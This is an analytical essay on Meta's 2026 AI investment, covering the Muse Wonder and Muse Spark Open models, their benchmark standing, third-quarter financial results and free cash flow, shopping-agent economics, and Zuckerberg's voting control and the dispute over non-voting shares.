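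The slogan also fits the free version of the app rather loosely. Muse launched with a free allowance of up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Sources. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and agents use up tokens quickly because they reread their notes at every step. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the price of Muse Wonder, the newer model, as $4 per million input tokens. At that price, the free allowance would cost a developer up to $400 a week. Meta's own costs are lower, and repeated text is cheaper to process, but the company clearly can't give everybody its best model for free.

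### Muse Wonder

On 12 October, Meta released two versions of its next model, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. It trained both at the Prometheus data centre in Ohio, so they were the first models from the large spending push that Zuckerberg and Wang had discussed the year before. Both start from larger base models (the result of pre-training) than Muse Spark did.

The interview's producers named memory, vision and coding as the main parts of Wonder's design. With the memory feature, which Meta calls Active Memory, the model keeps important facts about the user between conversations and looks up the relevant ones when a task needs them. If someone mentions a nut allergy in September, an agent planning a dinner in December should remember it.

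Meta's other new term, Active Focus, means carrying on with a difficult job, trying another approach when one fails, and asking the user before doing anything important. The simple formula above leaves out recovery from a failed approach. Meta trained both versions on long and varied tasks and tested their persistence with large software projects.

Meta's announcement also explains why the team doesn't fully trust public benchmarks. Two models can get similar scores even when one handles unfamiliar work much better. Researchers complain of "benchmaxxing", training a model to do well on popular tests without making it better at much else. The problem is worse for personal agents, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask them to do.

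To measure this, Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on two groups of tasks, one representing those it had concentrated on in post-training and the other containing tasks it had not targeted. It let each model reason for different lengths of time and plotted its scores on the familiar group against its scores on the unfamiliar one. Both models improved on unfamiliar tasks as they reasoned for longer, but at any given score on familiar tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger base model, which it says helps training carry over to new problems.

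This is a sensible experiment, and it supports paying for a bigger model instead of only refining a small one. But it compares Meta's new model only with its old one, so it gives no reason to think that Wonder handles unfamiliar tasks better than Claude or GPT. Meta also chose those tasks itself.

### Wonder against its rivals

Wonder Full's independent scores on launch day were very good, a remarkable recovery eighteen months after Llama 4. It got 56 on the Intelligence Index, according to Chen, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis had evidently changed its scale since then, because the newer Claude models also scored below 62.

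Fifteen days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index. It replaced several tests, gave science a quarter of the weight, and based 60% of the total on private questions or answers that labs can't study beforehand. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50, so Wonder Full could have scored no higher than that. In November, Artificial Analysis added the ordinary Muse Wonder and a new small model to the index (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

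| Model | Company | Score on the new index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |

The worst comparison for Meta is with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 11 points more than Muse Wonder at less than a fifth of the cost. A developer choosing by this table would have little reason to pay for Wonder.

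The drop may have happened because Meta, despite its criticism of benchmaxxing, had prepared its models too closely for the older public tests. The new index may also give more weight to things Meta cares less about. For example, research-level physics counts for a tenth of the score, but few people need it from a shopping agent. The published results don't show which explanation is correct, and both may be partly right.

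Wonder's relative position has probably weakened further since then. It was close to the best when Zuckerberg and Wang spoke with Collison. By December, two months later, it was still a good model, but Meta was outside the leading group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models, while Meta's November release, Muse Ember, was cheap but no stronger than Wonder.

### Why developers got the weaker version

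Developers can build Muse Wonder into their own products through a paid API. Meta offers Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its programming tool, so they can program with it but can't build it into apps for other people.

The most likely reason is computing power. The ordinary Wonder costs nearly $7 per task in the index, and the stronger version presumably needs more computing power. Meta can cap how much each subscriber uses, but a popular app built by an outside developer could suddenly send the model millions of requests. Keeping Wonder Full inside Meta's own tool also gives people a reason to subscribe and makes it harder for a competitor to collect its answers in bulk to train another model. Meta may also have been cautious about misuse.

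The restriction is somewhat at odds with what Zuckerberg told Sources in September, when he said he disagreed with rivals who kept their most powerful models to themselves. Five weeks later, Meta was limiting access to its own best model, Wonder Full, though less strictly, since anyone willing to subscribe to Muse Code could try it.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October, Meta released the open model Zuckerberg had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can take in a million tokens at once. It uses the mixture-of-experts design, so only 42 billion parameters are active for each token.

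Meta says the model runs on two Mac Studios, Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined maximum of 1,024. To produce a token, the machines have to read only the active parameters, or 42 gigabytes. Each Mac can read 1,200 gigabytes a second, which allows at most about 29 tokens a second if only one machine reads at a time. If every parameter were active, the limit would be one or two tokens a second.

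Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of the index in use that week. Several Chinese models scored higher, including MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46 and GLM-5.3 with 45, according to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). The headline translates as "America's strongest open-source model has just been released! Would it rank only seventh in China?" Muse Spark Open was cheaper to run, at $0.84 per task against about $2 for GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, according to Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026).

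Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, was more enthusiastic. He called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He thought the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it a version of Meta's August model, two steps behind Wonder.

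Lambert was more critical of the licence. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and anyone who puts the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse". The terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use its answers to train other models. He expected many people to ignore the terms.

Meta didn't have the best American open-weight model for long. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Amazon's Ergo was the best on 3 December.

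### Near the frontier, but not in front

Wang told Senra that, for much of 2026, Wall Street doubted whether Meta could produce anything in AI for all the money it was burning. Muse Wonder showed that it could. The sceptics' better argument now is that Meta has bought its way close to the frontier but has never led it. Lambert asked in October whether the company belonged with OpenAI and Anthropic or in a second tier with Google and xAI. The new index, released ten days later, suggested the second tier.

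It is slightly unfair to say Meta "bought" this result, since every leading lab spends enormous sums on chips and researchers, and Meta had spent heavily on Llama 4 without getting anywhere near it. The new team clearly achieved something, but coming close is worth less in this business than in most because open-weight models catch up quickly. Raschka measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind. In October it had scored 46 on the new index, two points more than Muse Wonder. A start-up that wanted to build a personal agent could use a model of similar strength without spending $100 billion.

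Meta says it never set out to beat its rivals at everything. Zuckerberg told Collison that personal agents need "certain mixes of skills". Wang said that in February almost everybody in the industry was chasing Anthropic's lead in coding, while he and his colleagues thought consumers were the better opportunity for Meta. The argument is convenient for a company that was behind in coding, but Meta chose to focus on consumers months before anyone knew how well Muse would perform.

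Some independent results support it. Wonder Full scored highest of any model on one test of professional work with documents, though it fully passed only 33% of the tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, another test of agents, Wonder and the very cheap Muse Ember matched GPT-6 Astra. Ember knows much less than similar models, but it declined to answer 64% of the questions on a knowledge test and had half Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of made-up answers. That tradeoff suits an agent, which can look up a fact it doesn't know but may do real damage if it makes one up.

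Other results are less favorable to Meta. Gemini 4 Argon beat all of these models on AutomationBench-AA, with 78% against about 68%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on the most heavily weighted test of office work. If Meta's models were especially good at agentic tasks, they would probably win more of these tests.

A fair trial of the Muse app with a competitor's model inside it would settle the matter. Meta already compares versions of its own models on real users, so it could run such a trial fairly easily, but no result appears to be public. For now, Ember is probably the best evidence for Meta's side. A company that wants to give agents to billions of people needs a cheap, dependable model at least as much as a brilliant one, and in November Meta had the cheapest model at its level.

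## Has the spending paid off for Meta so far?

Meta announced its third-quarter 2026 results on 21 October, nine days after Muse Wonder came out. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in the press release. That fairly describes Meta's advertising, which is growing fast and has relied on AI for years, but not yet the models that MSL trains, which bring in at most a small fraction of Meta's revenue.

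### Why profit fell

This table compares Meta's results for July to September (Meta, 2026) with its results for the same months a year earlier (Meta, 2025).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | +68% |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | −37% |
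| Net income | $2.7 billion | $9.9 billion | +264% |
| Capex | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion | −$12.7 billion |

Meta's operating income fell by $7.5 billion. This is a better guide than net income because it leaves out tax. Net income seems to have more than tripled, but only because Meta took a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion in the earlier quarter, in 2025. Without that charge, it would have earned $18.6 billion that quarter.

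The cause was a legal settlement. In August Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media, and it took a charge of $9.89 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Adding the charge back gives

$12.99 billion + $9.89 billion = $22.88 billion

which is 11% more than a year earlier. The settlement therefore explains more than the whole fall.

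An 11% rise is still rather poor for a company whose revenue grew by 26%. Revenue rose by $13.4 billion and costs, excluding the settlement, rose by $11.0 billion, so Meta kept about 18 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. A year earlier, it had kept 40 cents of every dollar of revenue.

Meta spent $15.0 billion more in the second quarter than a year earlier, and research and development made up $8.7 billion of the increase. That category includes MSL researchers' pay and presumably much of the computing power they use. Depreciation, which Meta spreads across its cost categories, rose by only $2.0 billion.

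Depreciation will rise a lot further. It was $6.4 billion in the second quarter (including amortisation), when capex was $31.1 billion. If Meta kept spending $35 billion a quarter for many years, depreciation would climb towards $35 billion a quarter too, however long the equipment lasted, because each quarter's charge would include part of the spending from many earlier quarters. That increase of nearly $29 billion is more than Meta's operating income, which was $22.9 billion without the settlement. Revenue will presumably grow in the meantime, and Meta would need that growth to avoid an operating loss.

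In July Meta still expected its operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025, but its October forecasts imply that it will be lower. Meta expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion and full-year expenses of $175 billion to $179 billion, as Moadel reports in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (2026). Those figures give operating income of $75.7 billion to $82.7 billion for 2026, compared with $83.3 billion in 2025. The settlement also accounts for this decline, since without it Meta would exceed its 2025 operating income at either end of the range.

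More legal costs may follow. Hours before the results, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has set aside an undisclosed sum. Li also warned of further legal risks, including trials about young users, according to *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026). These cases are unrelated to the decision to build MSL, but Meta has to pay for them out of the same cash.

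### Why free cash flow fell

The settlement had little to do with the fall in free cash flow. Meta will pay up to $18.59 billion over about ten years, with part of the total depending on what TikTok and YouTube do. In equal instalments, the maximum would be less than $500 million a quarter. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) to pay USD 18bln over 10 years* describes this as usual for large settlements, with companies recording the charge at once and paying the cash over time.

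Capex explains the fall. Free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion after $34.9 billion of capex means that Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion, compared with $30.0 billion a year earlier. The change in free cash flow was therefore

$2.8 billion (more cash from operations) − $15.5 billion (more capex) = −$12.7 billion

The quarters of 2026 follow the same pattern.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
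|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $56.3 billion | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second | $60.8 billion | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | $64.6 billion | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Revenue rose by more than $8 billion between the first quarter and the third, but cash from operations hardly moved. Timing explains some of this, since tax and supplier payments aren't evenly spread. But Meta also has to pay its AI researchers and cloud bills from operating cash before it buys any chips of its own.

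The investment writer Charlie Bilello pointed out that this was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026) raises the question of whether it was a one-off. It probably wasn't. To meet its forecast for the year, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion on capex in the fourth quarter. Even if operations brought in $40 billion, far more than in any other quarter of 2026, free cash flow would be between minus $9 billion and minus $19 billion.

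### Better advertising

Advertising earned Meta $63.1 billion in the third quarter, almost 98% of its revenue, so the AI spending could pay off soonest there. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together roughly account for the 26% growth in advertising revenue (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25). AI can help with both. Better recommendations keep people scrolling, so they see more ads, and better matching makes each ad more likely to lead to a sale, so advertisers bid more.

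Meta's advertising business is so large that a small improvement is worth a lot. At the third-quarter rate, Meta sells about $252 billion of advertising a year. If MSL's models raised that by just over 7%, the extra revenue would cover the $18.2 billion of yearly depreciation on $100 billion of servers, but not electricity or salaries.

It is hard to credit MSL with anything like 7% so far. Advertising also grew by 26% in the third quarter of 2025, six months before MSL released a model. On that quarter's earnings call, Zuckerberg credited AI ranking systems, which choose the posts and ads each person sees. Meta said then that advertisers were already spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through its AI advertising tools, though they would have spent much of that with Meta anyway.

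Meta's fastest revenue growth of 2026 also came before the first Muse model, Muse Spark. Revenue rose 33% in the first quarter, which ended a week before the model's release (Meta, 2026). Growth then slowed to 28% and 26%. Currency movements account for some of the slowdown (first-quarter growth would have been about 29% without them), and percentage growth is harder to sustain as a business gets larger. The older recommendation systems can explain the growth without Muse, though Meta may have needed something new just to stay at 26%.

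Li did describe one gain that came from MSL. Meta has begun to use Muse models for "content understanding", which means identifying what a post, video or ad is about so that it can be ranked for each user. In tests across Instagram, Threads, Facebook and advertising, the new models performed better than the old ones and cost over 80% less per item, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

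These were offline tests, run on stored data instead of with live users. A model that labels videos more accurately may or may not lead people to watch more of them. Meta did not say whether it had saved money in live operation, or how much it spends on this work. If it spends little, an 80% saving would not repay much of the $100 billion. Still, labelling is the sort of everyday task for which a good general model could gradually replace many specialised ones, and Meta has billions of posts and ads to process.

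Meta also reported results for its AI business assistant, which advises companies on their advertising. Companies that followed its recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions (sales or other results) at the same cost per conversion, and spent 9% more on ads than similar businesses that did not. These figures may come from different comparisons, since 5% more conversions at an unchanged cost implies only 5% more spending. Companies that take the advice may also be the ambitious ones that were about to spend more anyway.

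### Muse, model access and spare computing power

Meta has talked about three new sources of revenue from AI: selling through Muse, selling access to its models, and renting out computing power. It has published no separate revenue figure for Muse, but its accounts show that everything it sold in the third quarter apart from advertising brought in about $1.5 billion, which is the most the new products can have earned. That total includes headsets, smart glasses and business messaging fees as well as any AI subscriptions and model access. It was only $0.4 billion higher than a year earlier and $0.1 billion higher than in the second quarter.

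Muse had been out for only three weeks when the quarter ended, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the product. Zuckerberg estimated in October that about a quarter of the people who had set up an agent, or some 2.5 million, used it on a typical day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. That is a promising start for a business that plans to charge commission.

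The commission would need to come from far more people, though. Suppose each of those 2.5 million made one $200 purchase a month and Meta took 5%. (Both the frequency and the fee are guesses.) Meta would earn

2.5 million × 12 × $200 × 5% = $300 million a year

About 150 million people would have to shop at that rate to cover the $18.2 billion of depreciation on $100 billion of servers. Subscriptions could bring in money sooner. Meta would collect $2.4 billion a year if all of the first 10 million users paid $20 a month, though not all of them will. But Moadel points out that Muse needs a lot of computing power and must earn much more before it can make a profit.

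Meta has sold access to its models since July, when Zuckerberg spoke of "entirely new enterprise opportunities". The $1.5 billion limit applies to this business too, and competitors' cheaper models will make it harder to expand. Selling access could still be a worthwhile use of machines Meta has already bought, because any price above the running cost is better than leaving them idle.

Renting out spare computing power is the least developed of the three. Meta's planned cloud business had no outside customers when Moadel and Wallace wrote in October. Based on the figures Zuckerberg gave Collison, Meta would have to charge roughly $15 billion to $22 billion a year per gigawatt to break even, depending on whether his figure for running costs already includes wear on the chips.

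It isn't clear how much computing power Meta has to spare, since it rents capacity itself and seems too short of chips to sell developers its best model. Selling a lot of it would also be an odd kind of success, since it would mean Meta's own products couldn't make better use of the machines.

### Could shopping agents undercut the advertising?

Wallace raises the possibility that Muse's shopping agents could disrupt the advertising that funds them. Advertisers pay Meta to show products to people who might be tempted to buy them, but an agent looking for running shoes doesn't scroll through Instagram. If enough shopping moved to agents, shops would get less from each ad and bid less for it.

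Meta's ad business looks safer from AI agents than Google's. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine already wants shoes, and an agent could take over that search completely. Ads on Instagram mostly show people things they weren't looking for, which an agent cannot easily replace. But an advertiser could still pay for an ad and lose the sale if someone saw a lamp in it, asked Muse to find it cheaper, and bought it from a different shop.

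Online shops have the most reason to worry about this, and according to Rijo they contributed most to the growth of Meta's advertising in the third quarter.

Zuckerberg's answer, as far as his public plans supply one, is the commission, which would let Meta earn something from a customer who never saw an ad. Whether that makes up for the lost advertising depends on three numbers. Let *a* be what a shop spends on Meta ads for each dollar of sales that the ads produce, *s* the share of Muse's sales that would otherwise have come through those ads, and *f* the fee. Meta comes out ahead, before counting the cost of running the agent, if

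*f* > *s* × *a*

If a shop spends 10 cents on ads to sell a dollar's worth of goods, and half of Muse's sales would have come from ads anyway, Meta needs a fee of more than 5%. If Muse mostly takes sales from Amazon or Google, that share is close to zero and nearly any fee is a gain.

Wang's original argument for building agents also applies here. He said AI will free people's time for what they do on Meta's apps, and more time in the apps would mean more ads. This assumes that people will spend the freed time on Meta's apps.

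A simpler defence is that Meta can't prevent agents from shopping. If it kept Muse out of shopping, ChatGPT and Gemini would do the buying, and Meta would lose ad revenue without earning the commission. That seems right to me, but it justifies Muse as protection for the existing business, not as the large new source of profit that would pay for the machines.

Meta will also be tempted to sell ad space in Muse's recommendations, as it does in people's feeds. That would protect its revenue, but users might stop trusting an agent that buys whatever advertisers have paid to promote.

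None of this has hurt Meta yet, and the problem will become visible only if Muse succeeds. The average price of an ad rose by 14% in the third quarter, and Muse's 2.5 million daily users are less than 0.1% of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

### How investors reacted

Investors had plenty of warning about the spending. Between April and October, analysts raised their average estimate of Meta's 2026 capex by more than $14 billion, to about $140 billion, according to Gerut. In July, investors learned that Meta's quarterly free cash flow had dropped to $784 million from $8.55 billion a year earlier, as covered in Reuters' *Meta Cash Flow Craters As Zuckerberg Doubles Down On AI Spending* (2026).

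Investors initially welcomed the October results, and Meta's shares rose after the market closed on 21 October. Reports put the rise at between 2.9% and 7%, probably because they measured it at different times. Revenue had beaten expectations, and investors seem to have treated the settlement as a one-off. The next day the shares closed down 7%, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). That removed roughly $125 billion from Meta's market value, nearly a year's capex. Other technology shares also fell that day, but by much less.

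Meta's refusal to give a figure for 2027 is a more likely cause of the reversal in its shares than the higher spending forecast, which Moadel blames. So is the quarterly filing of 22 October, in which Meta put its future spending commitments at about $825 billion, up from about $700 billion in July. Meta had raised only the bottom of its forecast range for 2026, and the new midpoint of $140 billion was what analysts already expected. The New Mexico penalty doesn't explain the reversal well either, because the news came out before the shares rose.

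Lenders were uneasy too. 界面新闻's *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026) reports that a market measure of Meta's credit risk reached a new high that day. Meta was in no immediate danger, because it had more than $82 billion in cash and securities against about $81 billion in long-term debt. But that cushion had shrunk since June, and the commitments were about ten times the debt.

### What Meta has said about 2027

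Meta said in October that it was still drawing up its 2027 budget and expected "to continue investing aggressively". It gave no range for capex and, unlike a year earlier, no hint about the size of the increase.

Meta's contracts are more informative. At the end of March, the company had $47.65 billion of non-cancellable commitments due in 2027 (Meta, 2026). That figure rose to $81.7 billion by the summer and $121.4 billion by October, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Not all of this will count as capex.

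Meta will probably still spend well over $121 billion, because it keeps signing contracts and also makes purchases without committing to them in advance. In March it had committed to pay $42.25 billion over the rest of 2026, but its capex alone will be at least $115 billion over those nine months if it meets its forecast.

As another rough guide, if Meta kept its 18% share of the $1.2 trillion in industry capex that Melissa Otto expects for 2027, it would spend around $210 billion that year. Its operations currently bring in about $130 billion a year, so it would be about $80 billion short, nearly as much as all the cash and securities it has.

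Growing revenue would narrow the gap. Meta also plans to move some investment out of Reality Labs, but at this year's rate of losses, even closing that division would save only about a fifth of the $80 billion. Meta could borrow the rest or sell shares, including the new class it is creating. Phillips notes that borrowing would add expense and risk, while new shares could dilute the value of existing ones.

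## Who could have stopped the spending, and did safety enter the decision?

Nobody inside Meta could have overruled Zuckerberg on the AI spending. Directors, executives and investors could argue with him, and in 2026 three directors argued with him for months, though about his own shares, not data centres. Safety hardly appears in the published story of how he and Wang founded the lab.

### Who holds the votes

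Meta's Class A shares, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of the company, but he holds 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's proxy statement. BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder listed there, had 2.8% of the votes.

There are about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. If *a* is the number of Class A shares and *b* the number of Class B, his share of the votes is roughly

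10*b* / (*a* + 10*b*) = 3.42 / (2.2 + 3.42) ≈ 61%

Zuckerberg keeps his majority as long as 10*b* is larger than *a*, so he needs to own a little over 9% of the company. A Class B share turns into a Class A share when he sells it, so for each share sold he loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. Even so, he could sell almost a third of his shares before dropping to half the votes.

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can elect every director. Eleven of the twelve directors are independent under the stock exchange's rules, and the board has the formal power to dismiss him, but he could replace any directors who tried. Li and the other executives serve at the board's discretion. She could warn people, as Wang says she did, and she could have resigned, but she could not veto the spending.

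Shareholders had a chance to object in May 2026. NorthStar Asset Management's pension fund proposed moving to one vote per share over about seven years, and said that 88% of outside shareholders had supported the idea in 2025. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that this and the other outside proposals failed. Meta does not publish results by share class, so outsiders must estimate how ordinary shareholders voted. Illinois's treasurer led a proposal to have Meta publish those results, but the board called it unnecessary.

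Investors can still sell their shares, and lenders can charge more for loans. Both happened to some extent in October 2026, but these responses make the spending more expensive without stopping it.

### What the directors did

In the proxy statement, the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that the board had provided "active oversight" of Meta's AI strategy and infrastructure. The full board met eight times in 2025. In June, the month Meta announced MSL, the board set up a risk and strategy committee to weigh growth plans against their risks. The committee met twice that year. That seems very little for a period in which Meta rebuilt its AI division and planned to spend more than $100 billion, though the directors may have done most of the work in full board meetings. The minutes are private, and no director appears to have objected publicly.

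A court probably wouldn't have helped an unhappy shareholder either. Meta is incorporated in Delaware, where judges generally don't second-guess an honest and reasonably informed business decision, even if it loses a lot of money. They examine deals much more closely when a controlling shareholder gets something that other shareholders don't. So Zuckerberg had to bargain with independent directors over a new class of shares, but not over data centres that cost far more.

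### The new non-voting shares

On 21 October 2026, the day of its third-quarter results, Meta announced a third class of shares, which carry no votes. Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they own. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the effective date and lists raising capital, paying employees and buying companies among the uses. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) points out that Zuckerberg can use the shares in these ways without diluting his control.

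The timing was partly due to a proposed one-time California tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth, which might have cost Zuckerberg about $12 billion. Kimmitt negotiated with him alongside two other directors, the technology investor Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports that the talks grew so heated that the three directors discussed resigning from their committee. Xu disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg's.

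*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Zuckerberg asked for 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". If all the shares traded at the same price, the voting shares would have made up 1/21 of Meta's value. If he were also free to sell the new shares, he could have kept 61% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company.

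The committee offered a much narrower deal, a dividend of non-voting shares that Meta would pay only if the tax passed. Zuckerberg did not want to negotiate again whenever another state proposed a similar tax. In September he told the directors that he would soon have to start moving out of California. The directors particularly wanted him to stay "in close proximity to Meta Superintelligence Labs", according to the filing quoted in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). His importance to the AI project therefore gave him more leverage when negotiating over his own control of Meta.

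They settled on one new share for each old one. Zuckerberg can immediately sell a fifth of his, worth about $23.8 billion. He can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. He promised to live for eight years in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, with some exceptions. He may receive more Class C shares later if Meta's share price reaches very high targets.

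This table applies the formula above to some possible sales, ignoring any tax on the sales themselves.

| What Zuckerberg sells | Part of his Meta stake | Votes he keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 61% |
| One in 20 of his Class B shares | 5% | 59% |
| One in ten of his Class B shares | 10% | 58% |
| One in five of his new Class C shares | 10% | 61% |

A $12 billion tax bill is about 5% of Zuckerberg's stake, so he could have paid it with his old shares and kept a comfortable voting majority. The committee itself found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control". Meta also didn't urgently need the new shares to protect his majority while it financed AI. According to the filing, Meta could have sold an estimated $700 billion of ordinary shares before he lost his majority, enough to cover five years of capex at the 2026 rate.

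The new Class C shares matter more over the long term. For years Meta bought back its own shares, which helped raise Zuckerberg's voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026. It has now bought none for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI, and it keeps issuing shares to employees. The AI spending was therefore starting to reduce Zuckerberg's control slightly. Class C shares let Meta raise money and pay researchers without reducing his control, which removes one of the few personal reasons he had to limit the spending.

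### An approval without a meeting

Seven holding companies connected to Zuckerberg, which held 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan in writing on 20 October. Delaware law required no other shareholder approval, and Meta told the remaining shareholders that they did not need to do anything.

Meta, then called Facebook, had tried something similar ten years earlier. Its *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) also emphasised that a special committee had unanimously backed the plan. More than 70% of the shares not connected to Zuckerberg voted against it, and he passed it with his own votes, according to Libbey (2026), in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial. Google's founders faced even more opposition to non-voting shares in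 2012, but they settled the resulting lawsuit and issued the shares.

On 27 October 2026, two pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued to stop the new plan. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and that its members were not really independent of him. They also allege that his threat to move was empty, because the tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026. The committee did get him down from 20 shares to one, but Libbey notes that the directors also asked for terms that would eventually end his special voting rights, and that he refused.

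The investors allege that Zuckerberg threatened to block any sale of new voting shares to fund Meta's plans. If that is true, he was willing to make the AI project harder to pay for in order to protect his control of it. That would complicate the usual idea that founder control lets Meta invest boldly.

California's voters rejected the tax in November, but the agreement still stands. The Delaware court set a hearing for early January on whether to halt the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports a trial in April. The hearing and the trial may be stages of the same case, or the court may have changed its timetable.

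### Speed, patience and the metaverse

The October interview contains a good argument for letting one person decide. Wang praised Zuckerberg's readiness to change course quickly, and other evidence largely supports that description. Zuckerberg had a new lab within about three months of Llama 4's release, and he dropped the second round of layoffs just as abruptly.

Meta's board defends the two share classes mainly by arguing that they let managers think about the long term. It cites unnamed studies showing that such structures do not hold companies back. The argument is a serious one in the case of AI because Meta has to order its machines so early. After the share price fell in October 2025, a chief executive who feared for his job might have cut the plan just as Wang's team was getting started.

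However, Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, and they have also spent enormous sums on AI. Ordinary shareholders at Meta might have accepted the spending too, perhaps after demanding a clearer plan for renting out spare machines. Zuckerberg's voting control made it easier for him to go ahead, but it doesn't explain the spending on its own.

The case against founder control is that a founder's readiness to change course helps only if he realises he is wrong. Zuckerberg told an audience at Stripe's 2025 conference, "I basically don't believe in delegation." Someone who makes so many decisions himself has fewer people around him who can correct them.

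Both sides can use the metaverse as evidence. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg responded with layoffs and lower capital spending, so he did listen to them. But the operating loss at Reality Labs grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $17.7 billion in 2024. According to Meta's proxy statement, the division accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion.

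His defenders would answer that Meta survived, its profits recovered, and the same division makes the smart glasses that might one day end its dependence on Apple, and that an impatient board could have closed the division too soon. They may be right about the glasses, but this is a weak defence of the virtual worlds, on which Meta spent heavily for years after most people had shown they weren't interested.

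The comparison is more worrying for AI because Meta is spending so much more on it. If Zuckerberg takes an extra year to recognise a mistake at Reality Labs, the delay costs around $20 billion. An extra year at the 2026 rate of capital spending costs about seven times as much, though some of the equipment would still be useful. He can also change his mind faster than Meta can get out of its $825 billion of spending commitments.

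I think founder control let Meta rebuild quickly, but it didn't make the spending safe. Zuckerberg's votes protected both the metaverse and MSL from interference, and investors had no way to separate the good bet from the bad one.

### Safety in the founding story

The published accounts of the call, the memo and the $100 billion decision barely mention safety. None of the interview's twelve chapters is about it. The advice Zuckerberg remembered was about staffing, and Li's reported warning was about money. But the interview runs more than two hours and may well include a passing remark that went unreported, and Wang's memo is not public, so these accounts don't establish that nobody raised safety in 2025.

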